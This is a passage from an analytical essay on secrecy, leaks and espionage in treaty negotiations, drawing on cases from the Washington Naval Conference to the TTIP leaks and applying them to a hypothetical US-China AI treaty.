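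How governments found out also affected their reaction. West Germany had been close to the American drafters and then found that they were consulting Moscow first, which hurt more than never having been consulted. In Copenhagen, delegates learned about the host's draft from the press. By contrast, Washington itself told its five partners about the Oman talks before any newspaper reported them.

Four cases cannot show which condition matters most, because they differ in too many ways, including the number of states involved, and are well known partly because someone complained.

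The practical argument for letting a few states draft is strong. Suppose each state has a 95 percent chance of finding a proposed clause acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is about 90 percent with two states, about 40 percent with eighteen, and below one in ten thousand with 190. Governments can bargain and persuade, so the real odds are better, but someone has to write a text before bargaining can begin. Hunt (2015), in *The Birth of an International Community*, gives a similar and favourable account of the NPT, in which the superpowers worked together, Latin American diplomats took the lead among the other states, and between them they found a bargain that all but a handful of states could accept.

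But outsiders can push back against a private bargain in several ways. They can refuse to sign, as India did with the NPT, or look for another supplier, as Pakistan did. States that do join can keep demanding that the drafters honor their side, as some NPT members have for 50 years. The NPT offers some support both to defenders of small drafting groups, who mostly count signatures, and to their critics, who look at what happens afterwards.

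None of the four cases shows that a private draft made the states left out of the drafting trust the states that wrote it more. The NPT comes closest, but its non-nuclear members asked for regular reviews, a limited term, and inspections that would not expose their industrial secrets, which suggests they expected to need protection.

### Offering a US-China text to other states

The drafters of an AI treaty would first have to work out whose consent they need. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, observes that an agreement among leading states works only if states outside it are cautious, far behind, deterred or blocked from dangerous development. Most countries could be blocked in the London manner, by withholding advanced chips. The American rule of November 2026 on data centres abroad already attempts something similar.

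A few countries have more leverage. The only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips is Dutch. Gulf states host growing data centres, where a company could train a system that its own government had forbidden. Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a party, so the two drafters would have to find another way to bind its factories. Governments like these could hold up a US-China text with objections, as France did with the Oman draft, and it would be better to hear those objections before a signing ceremony than at one.

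The earlier threshold for trust, *l* / (*g* + *l*), can show how much trust a hesitant government needs before it joins. Suppose the treaty would bring a middle-sized state a gain of 2 if the sponsors are honest and a loss of 4 if they use the rules to hold it back. The state needs trust of at least 4/6, or 0.67. If the sponsors add benefits worth another 2, the threshold falls to 4/8, or 0.5. If the treaty also lets the state leave after five years, which halves its possible loss, the threshold falls to 2/6, or 0.33. The exit clause lowers the threshold as much as the added benefits do, and honest sponsors give up nothing by offering it, but it makes the treaty weaker against a state that joins planning to leave.

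The treaty needs to define the benefits precisely. Wasil and colleagues point out that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies attract members by helping them with peaceful uses, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications. Importing states know the risk of vague wording from the NPT, which promised exchange without listing what members would exchange. The London suppliers later wrote the list. A promise of a fixed amount of computing time each year would be harder to withdraw than a general promise of access, but an American administration that sees the country's lead in AI as protection would be less likely to accept it.

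Seats on the governing body are another incentive for these states to join. The IAEA's board has 35 members. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members with regional balance in mind. A similar board for AI could guarantee seats to the United States and China, but they could still lose votes, which is presumably why both would resist it.

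An AI cap would be easier to offer than the NPT was in one respect. Most nuclear inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers had to volunteer some of their civilian plants for inspection to soften the double standard. The largest AI training runs take place in the United States and China, so inspectors would spend most of their time in the two countries that drafted the treaty.

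Drafting an AI treaty privately with the United States would put China in an unfamiliar position. Timerbaev recalls that in the 1960s China tried to use the NPT as proof that Moscow was colluding with Washington. China joined the treaty only in the 1990s. It now says that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, so other states could fairly ask why China negotiated its first serious text on the subject in private with the Americans.

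Procedure is of limited help to the states with the least power or capability. In the earlier example of a cap on computing power, American developers trained with 100 units and Chinese developers with 30. ARthird country's developers might have only 1. A common ceiling of 100 would not constrain that country for many years, but a freeze at present levels would hold it at 1 for as long as the treaty lasted. Nine months of consultation would not make the freeze attractive to that country unless the freeze itself was open to amendment.

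## Guarding the draft and deciding when to release it

West Germany in 1966 and most delegations at Copenhagen in 2009 objected partly to how they learned of a draft and how late they saw it. Governments can agree who may read a draft, and when everyone else may, before they exchange any wording. They have written such rules in quite different ways.

### A commission that met in private

The 1972 treaty on missile defences created the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials raised suspicions about compliance and drafted procedures for tasks such as dismantling missile launchers. Its regulations of May 1973 required the commission to meet in private and "not make its proceedings public except with the express consent of both Commissioners". Either government could therefore keep the record closed indefinitely by withholding consent.

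The privacy made admissions easier. In March 1976 the Soviet side acknowledged that it had fallen behind in dismantling 41 older launchers. It agreed to send no more submarines with replacement missiles on sea trials until it had caught up, and neither government had to quarrel in public.

The rule worked only while both governments wanted the treaty to appear to be working. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter's administration told the Senate about the compliance questions, partly to reassure it about the next treaty. President Reagan sent Congress a list of alleged Soviet violations in January 1984, and the Soviet government published its own accusations within days. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that one American charge, about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, was correct. The regulations set no penalty for going public, and a penalty probably would not have stopped Reagan.

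### Four years of silence in the Pacific trade talks

The twelve governments that negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement, set a time limit on secrecy. Under a rule quoted in National Law Review, they planned to "hold these documents in confidence for four years after entry into force", or for four years after the last round of talks if no agreement entered into force. Officials and the people each government consulted at home could read the drafts. In the United States, those consulted included several hundred cleared advisers, mostly from business. Members of Congress had to read the text in a guarded room and could not take copies away.

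The public learned of the four-year secrecy rule for the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) from the cover note on a leaked chapter, according to Scoop's *TPP Papers Remain Secret for Four Years After Deal*. The governments said they wanted to keep the talks candid, as The Independent's *TPP trade agreement text won't be made public four years* reports. Kaminski (2015), in *Don't Keep the Trans-Pacific Partnership Talks Secret*, objected that the US government had also classified the draft as national security information, although it was about trade, and that the secrecy would outlast any useful public debate.

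American courts gave the governments some support. LexBlog describes a September 2015 ruling that such an agreement could justify withholding documents requested under freedom-of-information law. Less than a year later, a judge declined to treat industry's proposed changes to the draft as national security secrets, though he seemed willing to protect them as information companies had given in confidence. This account comes from *Industry's Proposed Changes to Draft TPP Not Protected Under National Security Exemption* (2016) by IP-Watch, which was a party to the case.

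The governments published the final text in November 2015, a month after concluding the talks, and signed it the following February. The United States then withdrew, and records from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the treaty's depositary, show that the original agreement had not entered into force when the remaining eleven countries concluded a successor in January 2018. A calendar date would have avoided ambiguity about when the secrecy ended. It ended in 2019 if the period ran from the last talks in 2015, but at the end of 2022 if the successor counted as the agreement, because the successor entered into force in December 2018.

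### Reading rooms in the US-EU talks

The European Union and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in 2013 and never finished it. From early 2015 the European Commission published many of the EU's own proposals and position papers. Critics of the TPP had already held up the EU's plans as an example in a letter to the Pacific ministers, published by EFF (2014). The United States did not reciprocate, as *TTIP* (Puccio, 2016) explains, so the consolidated texts stayed secret. A government can publish its own proposals, but the joint text stays secret unless both sides agree to release it.

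Few people could read the consolidated texts at first. Under the European Parliament's (2015) rules for its secure reading room, the Commission deposited a single copy of each text there, and only people on an access list could consult it, after a compulsory security briefing. According to The Independent's *TTIP controversy*, the Commission stopped sending out its reports in July 2015 and made national officials come to Brussels to read them. It told the officials that governments had put its reports into parliamentary databases, which gave hundreds of people uncontrolled access.

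IP-Watch's *German Bundestag Not Happy About Being Kept Out of TTIP Reading Room* (2015) reports that German officials could read consolidated TTIP texts at set times, but members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, could not. Its president, Norbert Lammert, protested publicly after the US embassy in Berlin refused members full access.

In December 2015, after 11 months of negotiation with the Commission, the Parliament won access to the TTIP texts for all 751 of its members, who could take handwritten notes. IISD's *European Commission gives in to pressures for increased transparency of TTIP texts* adds that the Commission promised reading rooms in all 28 capitals for members of national parliaments. The first opened in Berlin on 28 January 2016. Correctiv quotes the German economy minister as saying that it was not a milestone for transparency, just a reading room. A large leak in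 May 2016 ended the confidentiality of the consolidated texts.

A rough calculation shows why governments like reading rooms. Suppose each person with a copy has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999*ⁿ* for *n* readers, or about 5 percent with 50 officials and 53 percent with 751 members of parliament. If a reading room cuts each person's chance of leaking to one in 10,000, the chance of a leak among the 751 falls to about 7 percent. With 5,000 national legislators using such a room, it would be 39 percent.

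The reading room also makes the text harder to use. A legislator who reads a cap on computing power in an AI treaty may need an engineer to explain what it would permit. If she can't show the engineer the clause, being allowed to read it is much less useful than it seems.

### What Washington read in 1921

These rules restrain people who have agreed to keep a secret, but they don't stop a government from reading the other side's messages. The best-known case of this happened at the Washington Naval Conference.

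The United States opened the conference on 12 November 1921 to stop a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that dominated navies. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, proposed limiting the American, British and Japanese fleets to a ratio of 10:10:6. The Japanese delegation, under Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, wanted a ratio of 10:7 between the American and Japanese fleets. Naval officers in both countries thought the difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet.

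The Americans had a small codebreaking office in New York, the Cipher Bureau, disguised as a company that compiled commercial codes. Its head, Herbert Yardley, was a former State Department code clerk. The bureau had broken the Japanese diplomatic cipher, and during the conference it regularly sent Hughes translated cables. According to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985), the cables were between a day and two weeks old.

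The Japanese government cabled its most important instructions on 28 November, telling its delegation to avoid any "clash" with the United States and Britain and how far it could concede. The table shows what each concession would have meant under the 525,000-ton limit that the treaty eventually set for the United States.

| Tokyo's instruction | Ratio | Japanese tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for this | 10:7 | 367,500 |
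| Fall back to this if necessary | 10:6.5 | 341,250 |
| Then accept this, if Japan keeps the new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers limit Pacific fortifications | 10:6 | 315,000 |
| Avoid this if possible | 10:6, as Hughes first proposed it | 315,000 |

Hughes now had good reason to wait. On 2 December Kato told him that Japan's security required 10:7 and that his government supported the demand. Hughes could compare this with what Tokyo had written. He held to 10:6, and in cables of 10 December Tokyo gave up the higher ratio. In return, the three powers agreed not to add fortifications in places such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, and Japan kept the *Mutsu*.

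HistoryNet puts the gap between the 10:7 and 10:6 ratios at three battleships, but the final limits suggest a smaller gap of 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

### Whether the cables changed the treaty

Suppose a 10:6 treaty was worth 4 to the United States, a 10:6.5 treaty 3, and a failed conference 0. Hughes should have held out for 10:6 only if he thought Japan was more than 75 percent likely to give in. The November cable would have convinced almost anyone that it was. If Hughes already thought so, the cable made him more confident but didn't change his decision.

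He probably was. The American ambassador in Tokyo, Charles Warren, had concluded by 23 November that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement and would not back Kato if he took an extreme position. On 27 November, a day before the famous instructions, Hughes told Warren that he would stand by his original proposal. Markle thinks the intercepts mostly confirmed decisions Hughes had already made. But earlier intercepts had contributed to those decisions.

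In *United States Cryptologic History*, published by the NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, the historian John Ferris also doubts that the outcome depended on codebreaking. Britain and the United States both demanded the lower ratio and were in a strong position, and the New York Times had guessed where Japan would give way. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) gives the decrypts a little more credit for helping the negotiators bring Japan to its minimum position. Without them, a nervous Hughes might have settled for 10:6.5 in the deadlock of early December. That would have given Japan another 26,250 tons, less than one new battleship.

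Reading the cables also drew Hughes's attention to a trade that suited both sides. An intercepted cable of 20 October had shown that Tokyo cared about keeping the Pacific as it was. Hughes could offer this without giving up much, because he believed Congress would not pay for big bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that Japan came out dominant in the western Pacific. But Kato himself raised the link between ships and bases on 1 December, so the two sides would probably have found the trade without Yardley.

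### When Japan found out

The State Department withdrew its support in 1929 and the bureau closed. Yardley, out of work, published *The American Black Chamber* in June 1931, and it sold far better in Japan than in the United States. Japanese readers learned that Hughes had known their delegation's instructions while he bargained. The US government denied that the bureau had ever existed (NSA, *Herbert Yardley*, 2018). In 1933 Congress passed a law that blocked his second book, on Japanese diplomatic secrets (Nedved, *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, 2023).

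Ferris argues that the disclosures of 1930 and 1931 discredited the naval treaties in Japan, along with the liberal politicians who had made them. The effect of Yardley's book is difficult to separate from that of other events. Japanese naval officers were already campaigning against the 1930 treaty, and a nationalist had shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, in November 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and might well have done so without the book. But the book let opponents say that Japan had been cheated, and supporters could not truthfully deny the spying. The spying had gained the United States perhaps one battleship's worth of advantage, but it left America's Japanese partners exposed to that charge ten years later.

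### The advantage of being host

In 1921, Britain had better codebreakers than the United States but got little from them. Although Britain could read the main American and Japanese codes, only the Americans could tap the cables between Tokyo and the Japanese delegation, which crossed the Pacific and North America. The American delegation was at home and hardly needed to send cables.

The positions reversed at the London Naval Conference of 1930, where Britain, the host, read every delegation's traffic. US Navy specialists had warned that the State Department's codes would be "hopelessly compromised" and offered a safer system for highly secret messages, but the delegation did not use it. The Japanese admirals and diplomats sent separate reports to Tokyo in separate codes, mainly to hide them from each other. Ferris writes that for several weeks the British understood both factions better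 than either understood the other. Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, used the cables to design a compromise on heavy cruisers that all three governments could accept.

Britain also learned from the intercepts that Japan's civilian delegates were largely telling the truth, which gave it more confidence in an agreement with them. Secretly reading another state's messages can therefore raise trust, but only on the side that reads them, and only until the other side finds out.

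### Malware at the Iran talks

The talks on Iran's nuclear programme moved between hotels in Switzerland and Austria, so no party had the advantage of meeting in its own capital. In June 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that it had found an advanced spying program, which it called Duqu 2.0, in its own network and at venues linked to the talks. The program ran mostly in computers' memory and left few traces on their disks.

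Kaspersky did not name a culprit. Several outside analysts suspected Israel because the code resembled earlier malware they attributed to it, but the Israeli government denied involvement. No one has published evidence of which documents, if any, the spies obtained. The seven states still completed their agreement a month later.

If the suspicion was right, a state outside the talks gained access that a much poorer outsider could not have afforded. It would still have had trouble using what it learned. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2015 that Israel had spied on the talks and passed details to members of Congress, and that American officials discovered this by intercepting Israeli communications. Israeli officials denied spying on the United States. The White House was reportedly angrier about the briefings to Congress than about the spying.

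### Equal rules, unequal exposure

Suppose two states have 10 points of benefit to divide, and each would accept 3 if it had to. If neither knows the other's fallback position, they settle for 5 each. If only one has read the other's instructions, it holds out for 7. If both have, neither can bluff and they are back to 5 each. Let *a* be the chance that the first state reads the second's instructions, and *b* the chance of the reverse. The first state can expect

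5 + 2(*a* − *b*)

points, and the second gets the rest. With *a* at 60 percent and *b* at 10 percent, the division is 6 to 4. Both states signed the same confidentiality rule and both obeyed it at the table, but one of them kept its secrets better.

The weaker state has a few defences. It can give its envoy broad instructions in person and leave its fallback position out of every message, though it must then trust the envoy more. It can insist on paper copies and a neutral venue. It may also lose less by publishing its own proposals, since its rival has probably read them already, and publishing would let its allies and its own legislators see them too. It should keep the terms it would ultimately accept off computers.

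A third country outside the talks has even less protection. If the draft stays secret, that country must wait for publication, while a major intelligence power also outside the talks may already have read it. Early release would narrow this gap in access, which is a reason for openness that has little to do with democracy.

### Whether AI widens the gap

In 2026 the best AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses with little human help. American developers built most of these systems and limited the strongest hacking abilities to selected users. If intelligence services in one or two countries get such tools well before everyone else, *a* rises faster than *b*, and smaller states lose more from the same rule.

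AI may matter as much after the theft as during it. In 1930 the British took a month to decrypt a message showing that the Japanese navy would rather wreck the conference than accept less than 70 percent, and by then the negotiators had already made a provisional deal. Today, an intelligence service that copies a foreign ministry's files may instead be slowed by having millions of pages in a language few of its staff read. AI systems can translate and sort them overnight, so stolen instructions are more likely to reach negotiators in time to be used.

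But the gap depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, not on how much spying there is. If *a* goes from 60 to 90 percent and *b* from 10 to 40, the expected division is still 6 to 4, although both states are far less secure. If capable models spread quickly, the followers may even catch up. Defenders can also use these models to find and repair their own weaknesses first. This helps a ministry with skilled staff but does little for one running old software that nobody updates.

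Tests of hacking ability are also indirect evidence, because they usually measure whether a system can break into a prepared target, while a treaty draft may be on paper in a locked room. The gap between the leading AI powers and most other states will probably widen over the next few years. It is much less clear that the gap between the United States and China will widen, since both had large intelligence services before these systems existed.

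### Four schedules for release

Governments can publish every draft of a treaty as they write it, publish at set stages, wait until signature, or keep the working papers closed for years afterwards. Most combine two of these approaches.

| Schedule | Negotiators | Excluded states | Legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous publication | Must defend each change at once, so they bargain elsewhere | Can object to every change | Can follow the text, but may reward posturing |
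| Release at set stages | Can trade in private between stages | See the terms while others can still change them | Can object before the terms are final |
| Release at signature | Can present concessions together with gains | Can join or stay out | Can approve or reject the whole |
| Delayed archives | Keep rejected offers private for years | Learn what the drafters discussed, too late for this treaty | Can judge their negotiators later |

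Publishing each new draft suits a text that commits no state to anything, such as the chair's rolling text on autonomous weapons. For a treaty in which states trade one limit for another, it would bring back the posturing that private talks are meant to prevent.

Publishing drafts at set stages gives negotiators some of the protection of a closed meeting, if the drafters choose the stages well. They should publish interdependent articles together. The Council of Europe's consolidated drafts are a partial model. The rules should set the publication dates from the start. If governments decide on each release as they go, a delegation can press for publication to embarrass the other side, and outsiders will read meaning into every delay.

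If negotiators wait until signature to release a draft, other states and legislators can only accept or reject it. Publishing it shortly before signature helps a little. American trade law required the president to publish the TPP text at least 60 days before signing, and the governments allowed about 90. Legislators had time to study the agreement, but reopening one chapter would have required renegotiating with eleven other countries. A clause in an AI treaty between two countries would be easier to reopen, at least until other governments began basing their own laws on it.

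Archives open too late to inform the ratification vote, but they contain what the treaty leaves out, including offers that a negotiator turned down. An official who expects a historian to read her notes in 20 years has some reason to behave well, though she may also write fewer notes. It also matters whether records open or stay closed by default. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's rule, the record stayed closed if either government said nothing. A treaty could instead open its drafting records on a fixed date unless both governments agreed to hold back a particular document, such as one describing how inspectors detect a hidden data centre.

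## Responding when draft terms leak

A draft can leak before its scheduled release, as happened in the Pacific and US-EU trade talks. Negotiators then have to decide, often within hours, what to tell the other side, their own public and the governments that had not seen the text. Their response should depend on what the leak revealed.

### What a leak can reveal

Some leaks reveal a fallback position. If a newspaper prints one state's negotiating instructions, the other state can hold out for the worst terms the first would accept. But unlike the victim of a secret interception, the exposed government knows about the leak and can change its instructions before the next meeting. It has lost bargaining strength, but the other state has no new reason to think it would cheat.

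Other leaks mainly show that a partner cannot keep secrets. In the earlier example, the American negotiator would make concessions in private only if she thought the chance of disclosure was below 0.6. If a leak in Beijing raised her estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, she would go back to posturing, even if she still believed China would comply with a treaty.

A leak can also expose a gap between a government's public and private positions, which can raise trust as well as lower it. If Beijing publicly rejected inspections while privately telling its delegation to accept them, Washington would be relieved to read the instructions. Party rivals might punish China's leaders for the difference, though voters cannot.

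Finally, a leak may show that two governments have excluded a third state from negotiations that affect it. That state learns both the terms and that the other two were hiding them.

The method for updating trust after a promise also works for leaks. Suppose Washington's trust in Beijing is 0.4, and a newspaper prints a Chinese planning paper on how to move large AI training runs abroad once a cap takes effect. Perhaps 50 percent of dishonest governments would have such a paper leak, and 20 percent of honest ones, since their planners also write down bad ideas. Among 100 such rivals, the paper would leak from 30 of the 60 dishonest governments and 8 of the 40 honest ones. Washington's trust should fall to 8/38, or about 0.21.

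Suppose instead that the newspaper prints an ordinary draft full of square brackets, and that this kind of leak would happen to 30 percent of both the 40 honest states and the 60 cheats. That is 12 honest states and 18 cheats, so Washington's trust in Beijing stays at 0.4. This leak might embarrass Washington more than the first, but it is not evidence about Beijing's intentions.

### What 120 trade leaks have in common

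Governments hold trade talks so often that researchers can compare many leaks. In *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations*, Castle and Pelc (2019) assembled what they describe as the first dataset of this kind, with 120 leaks from 2006 to 2015. They distinguished offensive leaks, which are meant to push governments into more ambitious commitments, from defensive leaks, which are meant to roll back commitments that negotiators have already made.

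Leaks became more common over the decade and clustered around new kinds of legal provision. Most appeared defensive, because they served people who wanted to limit what their governments had promised. Leakers seldom explain their motives, so this conclusion depends on judging who stood to gain, and they sometimes misjudge what a leak will do for them. Still, the pattern is worrying for the drafters of an AI treaty, because almost every provision would be new.

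Castle and Pelc attribute most of the leaks to the European Union. Using party manifestos, they also found that leaks were more common when the average EU party was more opposed to economic liberalisation. That fits the idea that leakers try to rouse an audience at home. But a European negotiating text passes through the Commission and more than two dozen governments, so it has many more possible leakers than a Canadian one. The correlation could also arise if leaks and opposition to liberalisation both grew during those years for separate reasons.

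Castle and Pelc studied what leaks achieve by tracing one text from the negotiations between Canada and the EU through officials' internal messages and the press. The text attracted more negative coverage when it leaked than when the governments released it. Secrecy itself may make readers suspicious. Timing could also explain part of the difference, because critics had usually made their case before the official release, and governments choose a favorable moment to publish.

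The study measures publicity and the apparent aims of leakers, not whether Canadian officials trusted European ones less afterwards. A leak can bring disastrous press coverage without changing negotiators' opinions of each other. Trade partners also have less to fear from a breach than military rivals do.

### The Canada-EU and US-EU texts

Canada and the EU announced in October 2013 that they had reached a trade deal, but they did not publish the text. German public television put it online in August 2014. The Canadian government said publicly that it did not comment on leaks of "purported negotiating texts", according to Geist's *Industry Canada to Foreign Affairs After CETA Leaks*. Officials' messages, which Geist obtained under the access-to-information law, show that they were scrambling in private, and one joked that the broadcasters were "scanning as fast as they can".

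Industry Canada, the ministry responsible for some of the subjects in the agreement, asked the foreign ministry whether it could now have the complete text. Geist takes this as proof that ministries often did not know what Canada was agreeing to. Industry Canada may have seen only its own chapters, but even then its experts could not have checked how they fitted with the rest.

Canada and the EU officially released the text in late September, about six weeks after the leak. Critics focused on a clause that let foreign investors sue governments before private arbitrators, and in February 2016 the two sides replaced the arbitrators with a permanent court. The leak probably contributed little to this change. European governments were already objecting to the clause in July 2014, before the leak, and the leak gave critics the text only six weeks early in a dispute that lasted two years.

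A second leak shows how hard it is to reassure people once they distrust a text. In October 2016 the European Commission drew up a five-page declaration to calm critics of the EU's trade agreement with Canada, and that leaked too. Global Justice Now's *Leaked EU declaration on Canada trade deal* (2016) treated it as evidence of panic, but this British campaign group had opposed the deal throughout and would probably have attacked any declaration. The regional government of Wallonia had more influence because it could block Belgium's signature. It held out until late October and won further assurances, including a request for the EU's highest court to rule on the new investment court.

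In May 2016 Greenpeace published 248 pages from the TTIP talks between the EU and the United States. Earlier leaks had mostly shown European documents. *What the TTIP Leaks Mean for the On–going Negotiations and Future Agreement* (Alemanno, 2016) explains that this leak was the first to reveal the American position, which it did for 13 of the 24 chapters. Greenpeace said the papers showed that European standards were at risk. Alemanno found no proof that the EU was ready to give in to American demands, and thought the leak had, if anything, strengthened the EU's negotiating position.

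This leak probably did the EU little harm because the EU had been publishing its own proposals since 2015. Readers could compare its private and public positions and find little difference. The United States had published only summaries of its proposals, so the leak gave outsiders their first look at what it wanted in its own words. A government that expects leaks can therefore protect itself by keeping its secret text close to what it has already made public. The talks stalled later that year, but disputes over substance and the American election are enough to explain that.

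### The American position in the missile talks

Diplomats rarely tell the other side how a leak has affected their trust, but the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, did so over dinner on 5 May 1969, before the SALT talks on nuclear missiles had begun. His host was Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador to Moscow, whose memorandum is in *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel; Dialogue on the Middle East*.

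Dobrynin said Moscow was deeply suspicious of American aims. He mentioned the leak of a study linked to David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, which had "added to the difficulty" and which even he could not understand. But he said the main reasons were that Washington was delaying the talks and that Americans were accusing the Soviet Union of building missiles for a first strike. By his account, the leak had worsened distrust that already existed. He wanted the talks to begin soon, so he had a motive to make the Americans feel responsible for the mood in Moscow.

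Press speculation, whether or not it was true, had also made the Soviet side less willing to talk. American newspapers had suggested that economic pressure made the Soviet government eager for talks. This annoyed Dobrynin's superiors enough that they instructed him, over a month before the dinner, not to raise the subject on his own initiative.

Dobrynin also said such episodes were hard for him to repair because he had to win over a majority of the Politburo, while an American ambassador had only to convince the president and the secretary of state. He accepted Thompson's explanation for the delay but had not persuaded Moscow. A Chinese envoy to AI talks might have similar trouble persuading Beijing if a Washington newspaper printed an idea he knew had been discarded.

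A more serious leak came during the talks, on 23 July 1971, when the New York Times reported that the United States was urging the Soviet Union to join it in halting the construction of land-based and submarine-based missiles. The American delegation in Helsinki was about to present its formal proposal. Nixon later called the leaked terms the American fallback position. If he was right, the Soviets learned what Washington would settle for before they received that proposal.

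Leaks were already one reason Nixon and Kissinger used the back channel, and Garrity and Mahan report that both men thought officials were leaking to undermine their strategy. The day after the article appeared, Nixon discussed it with his adviser John Ehrlichman and Egil Krogh, who helped lead the small White House unit investigating leaks, later nicknamed the Plumbers. Nixon wanted lie-detector tests. He admitted he did not know how accurate they were, but said they would "scare the hell out of people". Investigators tested several officials but did not publicly identify the source.

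The record contains very little about the Soviet response. The State Department's index to its published SALT documents has a heading for press leaks but lists nothing under it from that summer's Helsinki round. An index can miss a passing remark, and Soviet files may contain a franker discussion. The delegations carried on, and in September 1971 the two governments signed two smaller agreements, one on nuclear accidents and the other on improving the emergency line between their capitals. They signed the main SALT agreements the following May. Any loss of Soviet trust from the leak was too small to stop the talks, though the leak may have hurt the Americans in the bargaining in ways historians cannot see.

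Research on espionage suggests caution about judging a leak's harm by the publicity it receives. A study published by Harvard's Belfer Center examined relations between states after one caught the other spying, in cases from 1985 to 2020. The episodes with the most publicity also had the worst consequences, but the publicity was almost always a result of the consequences, because governments made a scandal when they had already decided to punish the other side. Moscow wanted an agreement in 1971, so it had little reason to complain about a newspaper article that had given it useful information.

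### The telecommunications conference in Dubai

A leak can also change who takes part in a negotiation. In December 2012, members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. Member governments and companies that paid to join the agency could read the proposals beforehand, but the public could not.

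In June 2012 Jerry Brito and Eli Dourado, researchers at George Mason University, set up a website called WCITLeaks and invited people to send them negotiating documents. They published several, including a plan from European telephone companies to make websites pay to have their data delivered and, later, a Russian proposal to recognise each state's right to manage the internet within its borders. American technology companies and civil-liberties groups, which usually disagree on many issues, campaigned against both. That August the US House of Representatives voted 414 to 0 for a resolution opposing government control of the internet.

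The ITU responded in July by publishing the main preparatory document and inviting comments, but it did not release all the proposals. The leaks continued, and on 8 December, during the conference, WCITLeaks published a draft that named Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and several other states as sponsors. The draft would have brought the internet under the treaty and given governments equal rights to manage internet addresses. Egypt, which was also named as a sponsor, announced that it had never supported the document. The sponsors withdrew it two days later.

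On 14 December, 89 states signed the revised treaty and 55 did not. Those that refused included the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and most of the EU. By then the most far-reaching internet proposals were gone, but the text still had an article on unwanted mass messages and a non-binding resolution on the internet. Opponents feared that governments would use these to justify controls.

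The leaks probably helped to kill the December draft. They are harder to blame for the split, because the governments that refused to sign could already read the proposals through official channels. But the audience in their capitals had changed. An American delegate who might have accepted a vague resolution in exchange for something else now had a unanimous House vote behind her, so any such trade would have looked like surrender.

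Readers also treated one member's proposal as the plan of the whole organisation, and some commentators wrote about a UN takeover of the internet. Developing countries that mainly wanted revenue from foreign websites were drawn into a dispute about censorship. Drafters of an AI treaty could limit this confusion by marking each proposal with its author and status, although this would also show lobbyists whom to approach.

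### The 28-point plan for Ukraine

On 19 November 2025 news organisations began to report that American and Russian envoys had drawn up a plan to end the war in Ukraine. The main figures were Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, and Kirill Dmitriev, head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund. American officials gave Kyiv a draft on 20 November, and the full 28-point text was public by the next day. Trump wanted an answer within a week.

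The plan capped the Ukrainian armed forces at 600,000. President Volodymyr Zelensky had put their strength at about 880,000 that January, so the cap would have meant cutting them by almost a third. The plan set no limit on Russia's forces. It also required Ukraine to withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region it still held and to write into its constitution that it would never join NATO.

Zelensky told Ukrainians on 21 November that they might have to choose between losing their dignity and losing a key partner. He did not reject the plan outright, because Ukraine depended on American weapons and intelligence. The next day European leaders, joined by those of Canada and Japan, called the draft a basis that needed more work. They said its limit on Ukraine's forces would leave the country vulnerable to another attack, and that the EU and NATO would have to agree to the parts that involved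 them.

Confusion over who had written the plan made things worse. Several US senators said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told them it was a Russian proposal. Rubio then said publicly that the United States had written it, with contributions from both sides. The difference mattered a great deal to Kyiv, because an American plan would suggest that Ukraine's main partner was willing to leave it weaker than its enemy, whereas a Russian demand that Washington had merely passed on would reveal little about American intentions.

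American and Ukrainian officials met in Geneva on 23 November and announced a refined framework, which a Ukrainian negotiator said had shrunk to 19 points. Britain, France and Germany prepared their own text. Zelensky described a 20-point draft to journalists in late December.

| | 28-point plan, November | European text, November | 20-point draft, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian forces | No more than 600,000 | No more than 800,000 in peacetime | 800,000 in peacetime |
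| NATO membership | Ukraine renounces it in its constitution | Depends on agreement among NATO members | No constitutional ban |
| Donetsk region | Ukraine withdraws from the part it holds | Territorial talks start from the front line | Unresolved |

The redrafting improved the terms for Ukraine and came within days of the leak. But Kyiv had officially received the plan the same week and would have objected to the 600,000-troop cap in any case. The leak mattered more to European governments, which had no part in the drafting and might otherwise have seen the text only after Washington had pressed Kyiv to accept it.

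The changes also drew objections from Russia. President Vladimir Putin had said that the original plan could be the basis of a final settlement, but his adviser Yuri Ushakov dismissed the European text as unconstructive. A clause that one side considers bad may be the reason the other side agreed to talk, so people who use a leak to improve a draft may also remove the other side's reason to negotiate.

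Another disclosure followed on 25 November, when Bloomberg published the transcript of an October call in which Witkoff advised Ushakov on how Putin might raise a peace plan with Trump. Critics read it as proof that the American mediator was on Russia's side. Trump called it ordinary deal-making, and an envoy who wants a proposal to succeed may well coach both parties. The public could not compare this call with Witkoff's calls with Kyiv, because it had no transcript of those.

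### When a leak comes in time

People who defend leaks argue that secrecy prevents the public from objecting until it is too late to make a difference. Motherboard, a technology news site, argued that there could be no informed debate about the Pacific trade talks without leaks, because negotiators could answer any criticism by pointing out that the critics had not read the text.

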